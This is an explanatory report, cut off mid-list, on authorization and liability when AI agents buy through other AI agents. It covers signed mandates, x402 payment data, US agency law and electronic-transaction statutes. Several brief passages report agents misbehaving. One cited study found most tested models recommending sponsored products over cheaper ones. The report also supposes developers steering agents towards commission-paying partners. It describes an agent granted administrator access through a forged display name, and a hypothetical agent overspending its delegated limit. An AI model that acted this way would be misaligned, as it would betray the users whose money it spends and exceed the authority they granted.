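# Authorization and liability when AI agents transact on behalf of other AI agents

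## What happens when one AI agent buys through another

An AI agent is software that acts for someone. It can search, compare, fill in forms, place orders and pay for them. Some agents delegate part of a task to other agents, often run by different companies. When the last agent in the chain spends a person's money, a shop or bank has to decide whether to accept the payment, and if the purchase turns out wrong, somebody has to bear the cost. Both problems involve computer security, payment rules and agency law, which governs people and companies who act for others.

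A dinner party illustrates the difficulties. Dana wants to feed twelve people on Saturday, so she tells an assistant agent, A, to arrange the dinner on a budget of $600. Dana is the *user*, the human who sets the task and whose money the agents spend. The company that runs A and offers it to her is A's *operator*.

A doesn't do catering, so it hires B, a catering agent that another company runs. A tells B the date and the number of guests and lets it spend up to $400. B assigns the wine to C, the food to D and the table hire to E, each of which has its own operator, and lets each spend up to $150. C orders ten bottles of a suitable red from a shop at $15 each, for a total of $150. An adult has to collect the order because it contains alcohol. B, C, D and E are *sub-agents*, meaning agents that do part of a task for another agent. The permissions that Dana gives A, A gives B and B gives C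 form a *delegation chain*, and each permission is a *link*.

Instructions and money take different routes. Dana's instructions go through A, B and C, and each may reword them before they reach the shop. If Dana pays by card, the money moves once, from her account to the shop's. The $600, $400 and $150 are therefore permissions to spend rather than money the agents hold, and these limits have no effect unless someone checks them at the moment of payment. B also has to keep a running total, because three times $150 is $450, which is $50 more than B itself may spend.

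### Identity, permission and loss

When C's order arrives, the shop needs to know whether it really comes from C and whether C's operator is the company it appears to be. Establishing who or what is making a request is *authentication*. *Authorization* means establishing whether C may do what it asks, which here is to buy ten bottles with Dana's money. This is a separate check, because an agent can prove its identity and still have no permission to buy wine. *Liability*, the legal duty to bear a loss or compensate for it, usually comes up only afterwards, and it can come up even when the agent had permission, because the agent may still buy badly.

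Many businesses already fall short on authentication. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that when three agents share one account, every action looks the same in the logs. A company in that position could not show whether its wine agent or its food agent had placed an order, let alone on whose instructions.

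### Keys, signatures and tokens

A shop that has never dealt with Dana, A or B needs a record of C's permission that it can check for itself. A *mandate* is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay for, and within what limits. The *verifier* is the party that checks the mandate before acting on it, such as the shop or the card issuer. A few cryptographic tools make these checks possible.

A *key pair* is two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. In a sound system, nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time.

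The owner of a private key makes a *digital signature* by running a message and the key through a calculation. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If B signs a permission for $150 and someone later changes the figure to $450, the check fails. The check does not reveal who holds the private key, so somebody the shop trusts must vouch that the public key belongs to B's operator. The check also does not show whether the message was sensible.

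A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document that matches. One record can therefore refer securely to another by including its hash. If B's permission to C includes the hash of A's permission to B, nobody can later substitute a more generous version of A's permission without causing a mismatch.

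A *token* is a piece of data that software presents to gain access or to pay, in place of a password or a card number. Some tokens, called bearer tokens, work for whoever holds them, as a cinema ticket does. If C's software accidentally writes a bearer token into a log file, anyone who reads the file can use it. A key-bound token contains or refers to a public key, and the verifier accepts it only from a party that signs a fresh message with the matching private key. Someone who copies the token but not the private key cannot use it.

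This difference matters more as the chain gets longer. If A holds a bearer token good for $600, the easiest way to equip B is to pass on the same token. If B then does the same for C, the wine agent can spend the whole dinner budget. According to an O'Reilly article whose author is developing a token format to fill the gap, each further agent today either reuses the original token and has too much power, or has no token and leaves no trace of its authority. A token bound to A's key would not work for C, so someone would have to issue C its own token. The issuer could then write the $150 limit into it and apply *narrowing*, the rule that each link may pass on no more authority than it received. Dana may also want *revocation*, the withdrawal of authority before it expires, if she cancels the party on Friday. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app"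 buttons, handles a single link well but doesn't provide for chaining several.

### Who can answer for a loss

Cryptography can show which agent signed an order, but the agent cannot pay for the mistake. Otsuka and colleagues describe AI agents as having no legal personhood, so any standing they have comes from a human or an organization. Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, owe debts and be a party to a lawsuit, and companies have it because the law grants it to them. C owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over. Even if C controls a digital wallet, the money in it belongs to a person or company, and seizing it means taking it from them. Switching C off would return nothing to Dana. Any finding that the agent was at fault therefore has to identify a person or company to hold liable.

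Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that the card network paid for, names four candidates: the user, the platform on which the agent ran, the model's developer and the merchant. In the dinner example they are these:

- Dana, the user, who chose A, set the budget and wrote "Saturday" without a date.
- The operators of A, B and C. Their software picked the sub-agents, set the ceilings and placed the order. What Visa treats as one platform is here three companies.
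- The model developer, meaning the company that trained the AI model on which an agent runs. One developer's model may underlie all three agents, and that developer will probably never have heard of the dinner.
- The shop, which took the order, charged the card and could have refused.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) also includes the payment provider that executed the transaction and any platform that ranked the options among the parties that might be responsible for an agent's decisions. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, says there is no rule yet for determining which of these parties is responsible when an agent keeps within its spending limit but departs from what the user wanted. Visa says, slightly more cautiously, that clear precedents "may not be available yet".

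### What a second link adds

If A had bought the wine itself, the purchase would resemble ordinary online shopping, with A in place of a browser. Dana picked A and accepted its operator's terms. The operator knows who she is and can tell the shop.

Adding B and C removes most of that. Dana chose neither of them, and quite possibly nobody else did. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a chain of agents from three companies in which software picks each next agent while the task is running, so no human selects the combination. A company may not know which agents acted on its behalf further down the chain. The shop deals with C and may have no contact with Dana until someone comes to collect the bottles.

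Dana has contracts with A's operator and her card issuer. A's operator may have one with B's, and B's with C's, but Dana probably has no contract with C's operator. If C's mistake costs her money, she needs either a claim against A's operator for that mistake or a legal ground other than contract for pursuing C's operator. Agency law has rules for when a *legal agent*, a person or company acting for another (the *principal*), engages an agent of its own, but those rules developed around people and companies rather than software.

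Srinivasan also notes that harm can come from the way agents interact, even when no single agent's output looks wrong. Suppose Dana says "Saturday" on a Thursday. A writes "Saturday evening" to B, B writes "next Saturday" to C, and C takes that to mean the Saturday of the following week. Without a record of the messages between agents, a claimant would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the loss. Refunds are also difficult when each agent pays the next because, as Visa concedes, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has gone wrong somewhere along the chain.

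### How much of this already happens

In late 2026, shoppers often used AI to help them choose products but seldom let it buy them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% over the previous year's Cyber Monday, though this counts visits rather than purchases by agents. AI agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). Tools that let a single agent pay are new and still keep the user involved. For example, ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Some retailers ban agents altogether, as Steele notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

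There is far less evidence about purchases by an agent's agent. Mastercard launched a service that lets agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), but a launch shows only that a company expects demand. The best data come from x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment authorization. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to a public blockchain, where researchers can count it. Agents typically buy data, computing power or help from a more capable AI model. Buying a model's help resembles one agent hiring another, and it costs a few cents.

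*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains x402 uses. The cumulative total rose from about 1,500 by mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Researchers who traced the money found that a great deal of the traffic came from payers sending money to themselves, which costs them almost nothing because the facilitator covers the transaction fee.

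*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, and grouped wallets that shared a source of funds. It classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or around a closed loop, and another 63.8% as internal to one linked group of wallets. Some of the internal payments could reflect real demand on a platform that holds its customers' wallets, so the paper gives a range for genuine independent trade, from about $188,000 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name.

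In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million of likely commerce across three blockchains. A loose test attributed 7.5% of it (roughly $1.9 million) to agents, and a strict test attributed 0.6% (roughly $154,000). Both tests classify a payer that always pays the same price as a script, so they probably miss agents that use a single service. Even so, Hodge's estimate of $5,000 to $11,000 a month is tiny compared with the transaction counts.

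For a chain like Dana's, who paid whom matters more than the total paid. Ling and colleagues looked for money that went from one party through a second to a third and found almost none. Most of the money went from a fleet of wallets to a central recipient. This is decent evidence that agents on x402 rarely pay other agents who then buy from someone else. It is little evidence about chains in which agents pass along only instructions, because a wine order on Dana's card would leave no trace of A or B on any blockchain. There are still few documented cases of one company's agent buying goods through another's.

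### Two ways for the dinner to go wrong

In the overcharge, the agents have passed Dana's card number down the chain with the task, and the shop has stored it. C, the wine agent, orders 30 bottles instead of ten. The shop charges $450, although B had allowed only $150, because the card number doesn't show what C may spend. To the card issuer, it looks like an ordinary purchase. The charge is within Dana's own $600 limit, so only a check against B's $400 limit or C's $150 limit would have stopped it, and the shop had neither figure.

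In the case of the wrong Saturday, the order stays within every limit. C buys ten bottles of the right wine for exactly $150, on non-refundable terms, but books collection for the Saturday after the dinner. Wagman describes a similar case, in which an agent arranging a family holiday within a $5,000 budget books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend. Wagman argues that signed mandates, such as those of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, can prove what a user authorized but not that the agent understood it. If the mandate contained the calendar date, the shop could have compared it with the collection slot. If it contained only a price limit and a product, the order would have passed every check. In that case, the shop has supplied exactly what C ordered, and Dana's complaint is against somebody further up the chain.

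## When a person is bound by what an agent's agent does

When C books the wine for the wrong Saturday, the shop has done what it agreed to do and wants to keep the $150. It can enforce the order against Dana only if C's contract with the shop also binds her. People have traded through intermediaries for centuries, and agency law has a fairly settled test for when one party's contract binds another.

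In the United States the test comes mostly from state court decisions. Judges and legislators widely rely on a summary of them, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), although it is not a statute. A lawyer acting for the shop would ask up to four questions about C's order, and a single yes would bind Dana:

1. Did Dana in fact permit the purchase? This is *actual authority*.
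2. If not, did she lead the shop reasonably to believe that C had permission? This is *apparent authority*.
3. If not, did she accept the deal afterwards? This is *ratification*.
4. If not, did she carelessly cause the shop's mistake, or notice it and keep quiet, while the shop relied on it? Then *estoppel* may prevent her from denying that the order was hers.

If every answer is no, the shop can still seek compensation from whoever claimed to be acting for Dana, since a person who claims authority without having it normally owes compensation. Payment law separately determines whether Dana's bank has to refund the card payment.

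### Who stands in A's place

Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal shows that another person may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. Software does not easily qualify as a "person". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites section 1.04, which limits the role to individuals, governments, and organizations or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) reaches the same result by arguing that a program cannot enter a consensual relationship with a human.

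The test therefore fails at the first step if the lawyer applies it to A, B and C themselves. The obvious fix is to apply it to their operators instead. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, takes this approach, treating the party that deploys the system as the legal agent. Dana is then the principal, A's operator is her legal agent, and the operators of B and C are further legal agents in the chain. "C's authority" means the authority that C's operator exercises through C.

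This assumes that the operators agreed to act for Dana, which they may well deny. A's terms of service might say that the operator supplies software and represents nobody. Such a clause carries some weight but isn't decisive, because courts consider how the parties acted as well as how they described their relationship.

It is also easy to misjudge whom an agent acts for. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of an airline's booking agent, which may find a customer a cheap seat but acts for the airline, with the customer as the third party. By the same reasoning, if C belonged to a wine merchant and sold that merchant's stock, it would act for the merchant. If B's operator had quoted Dana a fixed price for a finished dinner, the operator would be a caterer buying wine on its own account, and Dana would have no contract with the wine shop. Kolt quotes an official comment that such roles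 are often ambiguous and that the same actor may change roles partway through a transaction. In Dana's case, the spending limits and the use of her card point towards agency, so the rest of the test is worth applying.

### What Dana permitted

A legal agent has actual authority under section 2.01 when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must fit what the principal has communicated by words or conduct, but it does not require an explicit instruction. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Nobody approved that price, but the choice was probably within the assistant's authority because the task was urgent and there were no other directions.

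Dana's instruction gave just as little detail and didn't mention wine. Most people would expect a dinner party to include some, and ten bottles is a little under one per guest. Thirty bottles are harder to justify however the request is read, and C also had an express limit of $150, so the $450 order falls outside C's actual authority.

It is harder to say what C "believed", since Kolt describes finding out what an AI agent believes as both challenging and controversial. The objective half of the test is easier to apply, because a court can ask what a sensible human buyer would have concluded from the messages C received. But the legal agent is also supposed to have held the belief, and perhaps nobody at C's operator ever saw the order. A court would then have to treat the operator as believing whatever its software acted on, or drop that half of the test.

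Whether C had actual authority to choose the wrong Saturday depends on the objective half of the test, because B's "next Saturday" could mean either date. If a sensible buyer would have gone ahead, C had actual authority, and Dana is bound to a useless collection slot but has a complaint against somebody further up the chain. If a sensible buyer would have asked first, C lacked actual authority, and the shop needs another ground for holding Dana to the purchase. Kolt notes that legal agents sometimes have a duty to ask, and suggests training AI agents to remain uncertain about what their principals want so that they ask more often, as A could have done on Thursday with one short question.

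Another gap is that Section 2.01 concerns what the principal has communicated to the legal agent, and Dana communicated nothing to C. C got its permission from B, which got its own from A. That permission is valid only if A and B had the power to pass it on.

### Whether A could hire B, and B could hire C

Traditionally, a legal agent may not delegate, because a principal who chooses someone for their judgment has not agreed to rely on anyone else's. Section 3.15 makes an exception when the legal agent has actual or apparent authority to appoint another to do part of its work. According to Kolt, an official comment recognizes that authority in two situations. In the first, the principal's words or conduct give the legal agent reason to believe that the principal consents. In the second, an emergency or unforeseen event requires action to protect the principal, who cannot be reached.

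The emergency exception will seldom help an AI agent, because A can send Dana a message in a second. A's authority to appoint B will therefore usually depend on Dana's consent. She may have given it by accepting terms of service that mention third-party agents, or by continuing to use A after receipts showed that it delegated work. Consent may also be implied by the nature of the task, if it is something a software assistant can't do itself, such as cooking. Consent to B does not necessarily cover C, because B's operator needs its own authority to appoint C's. A clause under which A "may use specialist partners" leaves open whether those partners may use partners of their own. If either appointment was unauthorized, C had no actual authority to buy even the right ten bottles.

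If the appointment is valid, section 3.15 makes the company that C's operator runs a legal agent of both Dana and B's operator, so it owes Dana duties directly. Under the same section, a legal agent is responsible to its principal for the conduct of any legal agent it appoints, so Dana can complain to A's operator about a mistake by C's operator.

If A itself made the appointment, that protection would be worthless, because Section 3.15 would make A responsible to Dana and A has no assets to pay with. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the software cannot even be a legal sub-agent of the company that provides it. Software cannot be personally liable, and it cannot put the user's interests ahead of the provider's, because developers' instructions override users'. The paper concludes that the provider has to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

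Section 3.15 supports this conclusion more directly, since it defines a legal sub-agent as a person whom a legal agent appoints. A harder problem is that no person at A's operator chose B. The best answer is probably that the operator made that choice in advance by deploying a program that could hire others, just as a company that installs a vending machine agrees to sales that none of its staff will witness.

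An agent that introduces another agent does not always appoint it. Suppose A shows Dana three catering agents, and she taps on B and accepts its terms. A has then helped her choose another legal agent, B's operator, who works for her directly. A's operator may still be at fault if it recommended B carelessly, but it is not liable for B's later mistakes as it would be under section 3.15. Much the same is true of an estate agent who recommends a surveyor. Courts would look at who could instruct B, who could dismiss it and who had to pay it. Operators have an incentive to design the screen so that the user appears to choose, because one tap by Dana could move a good deal of risk onto her.

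### What the shop could reasonably believe

Even if a link in the chain was invalid, the shop can argue that C had apparent authority. Under sections 2.03 and 3.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. C's own statements can't meet the second requirement, so an order that reads "on behalf of Dana" doesn't by itself give C apparent authority, even if it is convincing.

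The shop therefore needs to find something that Dana did, and the best candidate is that she gave A her card details. If A had bought the wine itself, this would be decent evidence, because people hand over card details so that merchants will accept them. It is much weaker evidence by the third link in the chain, where the shop receives a card number from a program it doesn't know, as it would if a thief were using the card. If the shop trusted the order because the payment went through, it was relying more on the bank's approval than on anything Dana did.

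A lawyer for the shop would reply that "traceable" is loose enough to cover Dana, since she started the chain and could have guessed that a caterer would need to pay suppliers. A court might accept that argument. It would do so more readily if C had placed three earlier orders at the same shop and Dana had collected and paid for them without complaint, because the shop would then have seen her honor C's purchases.

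Dana's acceptance of A's terms helps the shop even less. The terms may help to show actual authority, but the shop has never read them, so it cannot have based a belief on them. That might change if A's operator published a notice that any agent carrying its credential was buying for one of its users, with that user's consent. The shop could then trace its belief from the credential to the notice, and then to the terms Dana accepted. Whether a court would accept such an indirect connection is an open question.

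Apparent authority also affects how much Dana owes. If the shop reasonably believed that C could buy wine for her and saw no mention of a spending limit, she owes the full $450 despite the private instruction to spend no more than $150. Section 8.09 requires a legal agent to stay within its actual authority, so she would have a claim against the operator that broke the limit, but she would have to pay the shop first. If the order had come with a record of the $150 limit, the shop could not reasonably have believed that C was authorized to spend $450.

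C may also order without naming its customer. Lawyers call Dana an *undisclosed* principal if the shop doesn't know that she exists, and an *unidentified* one if it knows that C is buying for somebody but not for whom. Desai and Riedl explain that in both cases the legal agent becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal, because the shop had no chance to judge whether the principal could pay. C's operator would then owe the shop the price of the wine, which is a good reason to program C to name its customer. If Dana is undisclosed, section 2.06 also prevents her from relying on private instructions that cut a legal agent's authority below what the shop would reasonably have assumed had it known about her.

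### Accepting the deal later, or failing to deny it

Ratification cures a lack of authority after the event. Dana ratifies the order if she knows the important facts and either says she accepts it or acts in a way that only makes sense if she does. Collecting all 30 bottles and serving them on Saturday would be enough. She has to accept or reject the whole deal, so she has no right to take only the ten bottles she wanted, though the shop may agree to take back the other twenty.

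The knowledge requirement matters more than usual when software handles the paperwork. An automatic payment from Dana's card does not show that she knew about the 30 bottles. A confirmation from A to the shop doesn't show it either, and a party that lacked authority to make a deal normally can't supply the missing consent by approving it. But if A forwards the receipt to Dana and she replies "fine", she has probably ratified the $450 order.

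Estoppel covers people who never communicated anything about the supposed agent. Under section 2.05, Dana may be liable if the shop justifiably acted to its detriment because it believed the order was hers. The shop must also show either that she caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or that she knew of it, knew others might act on it, and took no reasonable steps to correct them. Suppose the shop writes to her on Friday morning that it is about to order two extra cases from a supplier that doesn't accept returns. She reads the message, sees something has gone wrong and decides to deal with it after the party. If the shop then buys the cases, she may have to cover its loss.

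The shop's message may go to A's inbox and never reach Dana. Agency law generally treats what a legal agent learns in the course of its work as known to the principal. If that rule applies to an operator whose software received the message, Dana could have notice of a problem that no human has read about. That result would be harsh for a consumer, and a court might be reluctant to impose it.

### After Dana cancels

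On Friday afternoon Dana calls off the party and tells A. Under section 3.10, a principal may withdraw actual authority at any time, whatever the contract with the legal agent provides, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the legal agent has notice. A's authority ends at once, but C has heard nothing. If C orders the wine ten minutes later, its operator can still argue that it reasonably believed Dana wanted the wine. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without a message, when circumstances should make it clear that the principal would no longer consent. If D had told C that the dinner was off, C could not have kept buying merely because B hadn't written.

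Even after C has been told that its authority has ended, it may still be able to bind Dana. Under Section 3.11, ending C's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the shop can no longer reasonably believe that C has actual authority. Lawyers call this *lingering* authority. The classic example is a fired salesman whose regular customers haven't heard that he was fired. If the shop has filled C's orders for Dana before, her message to A does not change what the shop believes. She would have to tell the shop, or make sure that it checks a source that shows the withdrawal. Disabling C's token would block its orders only at shops that check the token.

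### Statutes that treat the agent as a tool

Legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before language models, without asking whether software is a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as reproduced by OpenJurist, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to records, without an individual reviewing each step. Section 101(h) bars challenges to a contract based solely on the involvement of one or more electronic agents in forming it. Because the provision allows for more than one agent, it suits a chain like Dana's.

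State law goes further. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Under section 14, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* provision, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. If the shop sells through its own software, C and the shop's system can therefore conclude a binding sale without anyone knowing about it at the time. Under the Maine Legislature's version of the section, ordinary contract law determines the terms of the contract.

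UETA and E-SIGN both assume that an electronic agent's action can be attributed to a particular person. UETA covers the electronic agents "of the parties", which presupposes that it is already clear whose agent each one is. E-SIGN protects a contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and a newsletter from the company TinyFish points out that the Act never explains what makes an action attributable. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. The drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool and its output as the act of whoever used it.

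The statutes work well with one agent. If Dana uses A to buy wine, the order is her act. With three agents, it is far from clear that Dana "used" C, because C's operator runs the program, B gave it the task, and Dana does not know it exists. The statutes remove the objection that no human approved the order, but a lawyer still has to use agency law to establish the links between C's operator and Dana.

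UETA's rule on mistakes has a similar gap. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 bottles instead of ten, if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, deal properly with any goods received and take no benefit from them. Dana could not use this rule because C, which is not an individual, ordered the 30 bottles. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which gives less certain relief.

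The most recent attempt at a general rule is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial legislation. It becomes law only where a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the Model Law covers contracts that involve artificial intelligence and transactions between machines. UNCITRAL also defined automated systems to include those that do not behave deterministically, so the definition includes language models.

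Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to any attribution procedure that the parties have agreed on, and otherwise attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Broadly, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. An order for 3,000 bottles from a private customer ought to make a shop suspicious, whereas an order for 30 could be for a wedding. Dana's position on attribution is roughly the same under the Model Law as under UETA, because someone still has to decide who "uses" the third agent in a chain.

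*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) notes that the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025, which are aimed more directly at shoppers. The paper itself offers terms for businesses, and is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. Companies that run agents could use such terms to agree in advance whose agent is whose, but a contract between operators would not bind Dana or a shop that never signed it.

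### What tribunals have decided

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its software involves Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a regular ticket and claim the reduced fare after travelling. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

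Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. It awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Business Law Today reports that the airline also had to pay interest and the tribunal's fees, and cautions that this was not a court decision.

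*Moffatt* supports the view that an operator can't avoid liability by blaming its software, but it gives little support for binding Dana. The chatbot acted for the seller, on the seller's own site, and the claim was about carelessly given information rather than a contract the chatbot had made. The tribunal didn't have to decide what authority a customer had given to an agent, or to that agent's agent.

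An American ruling comes closer to treating the operator as the legal agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in July 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged legal agent was the vendor rather than its software, and Dana's case requires the same substitution. But the court only let the claim proceed, and the dispute was about hiring rather than the power to make a purchase.

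### The dispute over borrowing agency law

Scholars largely agree that today's software can't itself be a legal agent. They disagree about how much of agency law still applies once a company is treated as the agent instead. Kolt finds the traditional categories useful for identifying what can go wrong, and lists questions about sub-agents that the law has not addressed: whether an AI agent may recruit human helpers, whether a sub-agent must report to the user or only to the agent that hired it, and which of the two it should side with when they conflict. Kolt is much less hopeful about the traditional remedies of commissions, supervision and lawsuits, because they were designed for people and penalties do not deter software that works quickly and opaquely.

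Desai and Riedl accept that software does not feel fear, but they think this matters less than it seems. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the order, and it usually has to order through an application programming interface, a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. The seller can require the customer's identity and the limits of the agent's authority before accepting the order, whereas a human intermediary can lie about both. Desai and Riedl also criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties such as sellers, whose need to rely on intermediaries is a major reason for having agency law.

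Their argument is strong for one agent and one seller. But at the third link, the shop's interface can check C's credentials without receiving any information about the permissions that A gave B and B gave C. Blycha and colleagues argue more generally that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They have an interest in finding this gap because they propose their own system of registered agents to fill it, but section 3.15 supports their claim. A valid token does not show that Dana agreed to let B hire C.

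Lee (2025) points out in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market AI agents continue to influence them while the agents supposedly act for their users. Lee calls these companies *shadow principals* and argues that agency law has no adequate tools for them. If A's developer had trained it to favour caterers that pay a commission, A would be serving someone besides Dana, and she would have no way of telling. Existing rules allow a legal agent to serve two principals in the same transaction, but section 8.06 requires it to deal fairly with both and tell each about the other, which a hidden influence by definition fails to satisfy.

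Lee's problem is smaller if the operator is the legal agent. A company that steers its software towards its partners then looks more like a disloyal legal agent than a second principal. Section 8.02 already forbids legal agents to take material benefits from third parties in the principal's transactions without the principal's consent. That answer doesn't work when one company trained the model and another runs the agent, as will often happen, because the trainer never undertook to act for Dana. Lee would adapt agency law to such companies rather than abandon it.

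Cheong, Hua and colleagues take the most sceptical position in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They argue that agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. They also collect evidence that AI agents fail at the duties a legal agent owes. In one study they cite, most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, someone gained administrator access to an agent just by using a false display name in a new channel.

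Much of this evidence concerns how well an agent would serve Dana, not whether it can bind her. Human legal agents can be disloyal, careless and bad at following instructions, and their principals must still honour the contracts those agents make with apparent authority. The law requires this to protect the shop. So Dana may still owe $450 even if AI agents are unfit for the role, as Cheong and colleagues maintain.

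The false display name undermines the test for actual authority. That test depends on what the principal communicated, and an agent that can't tell its principal's messages from a stranger's can't know what authority it has. If C ordered the wine because of a message forged to look like B's, nobody in the chain had permitted the purchase, and the shop would have to show that Dana did something to make C look authorized. The easiest proof would be a statement from Dana herself that the shop had read and checked before accepting the order, because the statement would count as hers however many companies stood between them.

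## Turning a person's instruction into a signed payment mandate

A statement from Dana that the shop could check itself would settle most arguments about authority. Card companies have collected something close to this for years because online shops take card numbers from people they can't see. Their methods are designed for purchases where a person is at the checkout, or was earlier. The newer protocols are meant to preserve the proof when that person is away and an agent does the buying.

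### What a card payment already proves

The usual check is 3-D Secure. EMVCo, which maintains the card industry's common specifications, describes it as a way to authenticate consumers and prevent fraud when no card is present. The shop sends the card issuer details of the purchase and the customer's device. If these look typical of the cardholder, the issuer accepts them. Otherwise, it asks the customer for further proof, such as a fingerprint in the banking app or a one-time code. The issuer then returns a value that the shop attaches to its payment request.

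That value shows that the issuer believed it was dealing with the cardholder, but not that she had looked at the cart. If A ordered the wine from a server in a data centre, the issuer would see an unfamiliar device and might text Dana a code for an order she knew nothing about. If she passed the code to A, the record would wrongly suggest that she was at the checkout. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, counts 3-D Secure among the tools the industry built when a person placed every order and the shop only had to identify that person.

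European law goes further. For most online payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards require two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. They also require *dynamic linking*, which means that the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and that payee. Nobody could then turn Dana's approval of $150 for the wine shop into a charge of $450 or send the money elsewhere, but her bank still wouldn't know whether the $150 bought ten bottles or one. Somebody also has to know the amount and the payee before asking for her approval, and on Thursday A hasn't picked a shop yet.

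Stored-card charges are the one older design meant for an absent customer. A subscriber gives her card to a merchant, usually with a full check the first time, and agrees to later charges. The merchant then charges the card without her, marking the payment as merchant-initiated and referring back to the first one. This shows that she once gave this merchant her card, but the issuer never sees the contract that states what she agreed to pay and when. The method also needs an existing relationship, and Dana has none with the wine shop. In the overcharge, the shop had her card number but no such agreement.

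None of the three gives the shop a record of what an absent, first-time customer wanted. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says a consumer's intent is clear when she taps a card, but much less so when an agent acts on instructions that are hours or days old.

### The five roles in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to fill that gap. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is away, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. It is easiest to follow with one agent, so suppose that A buys the wine itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

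- The *shopping agent* finds the goods, fills the cart and places the order. This is A.
- The *credential provider* holds Dana's means of payment and releases it for a particular purchase. Her digital wallet could do this.
- The *merchant* is the wine shop, which has to confirm that A may buy these particular items.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the shop's card payments and confirms that the payment belongs to this order.
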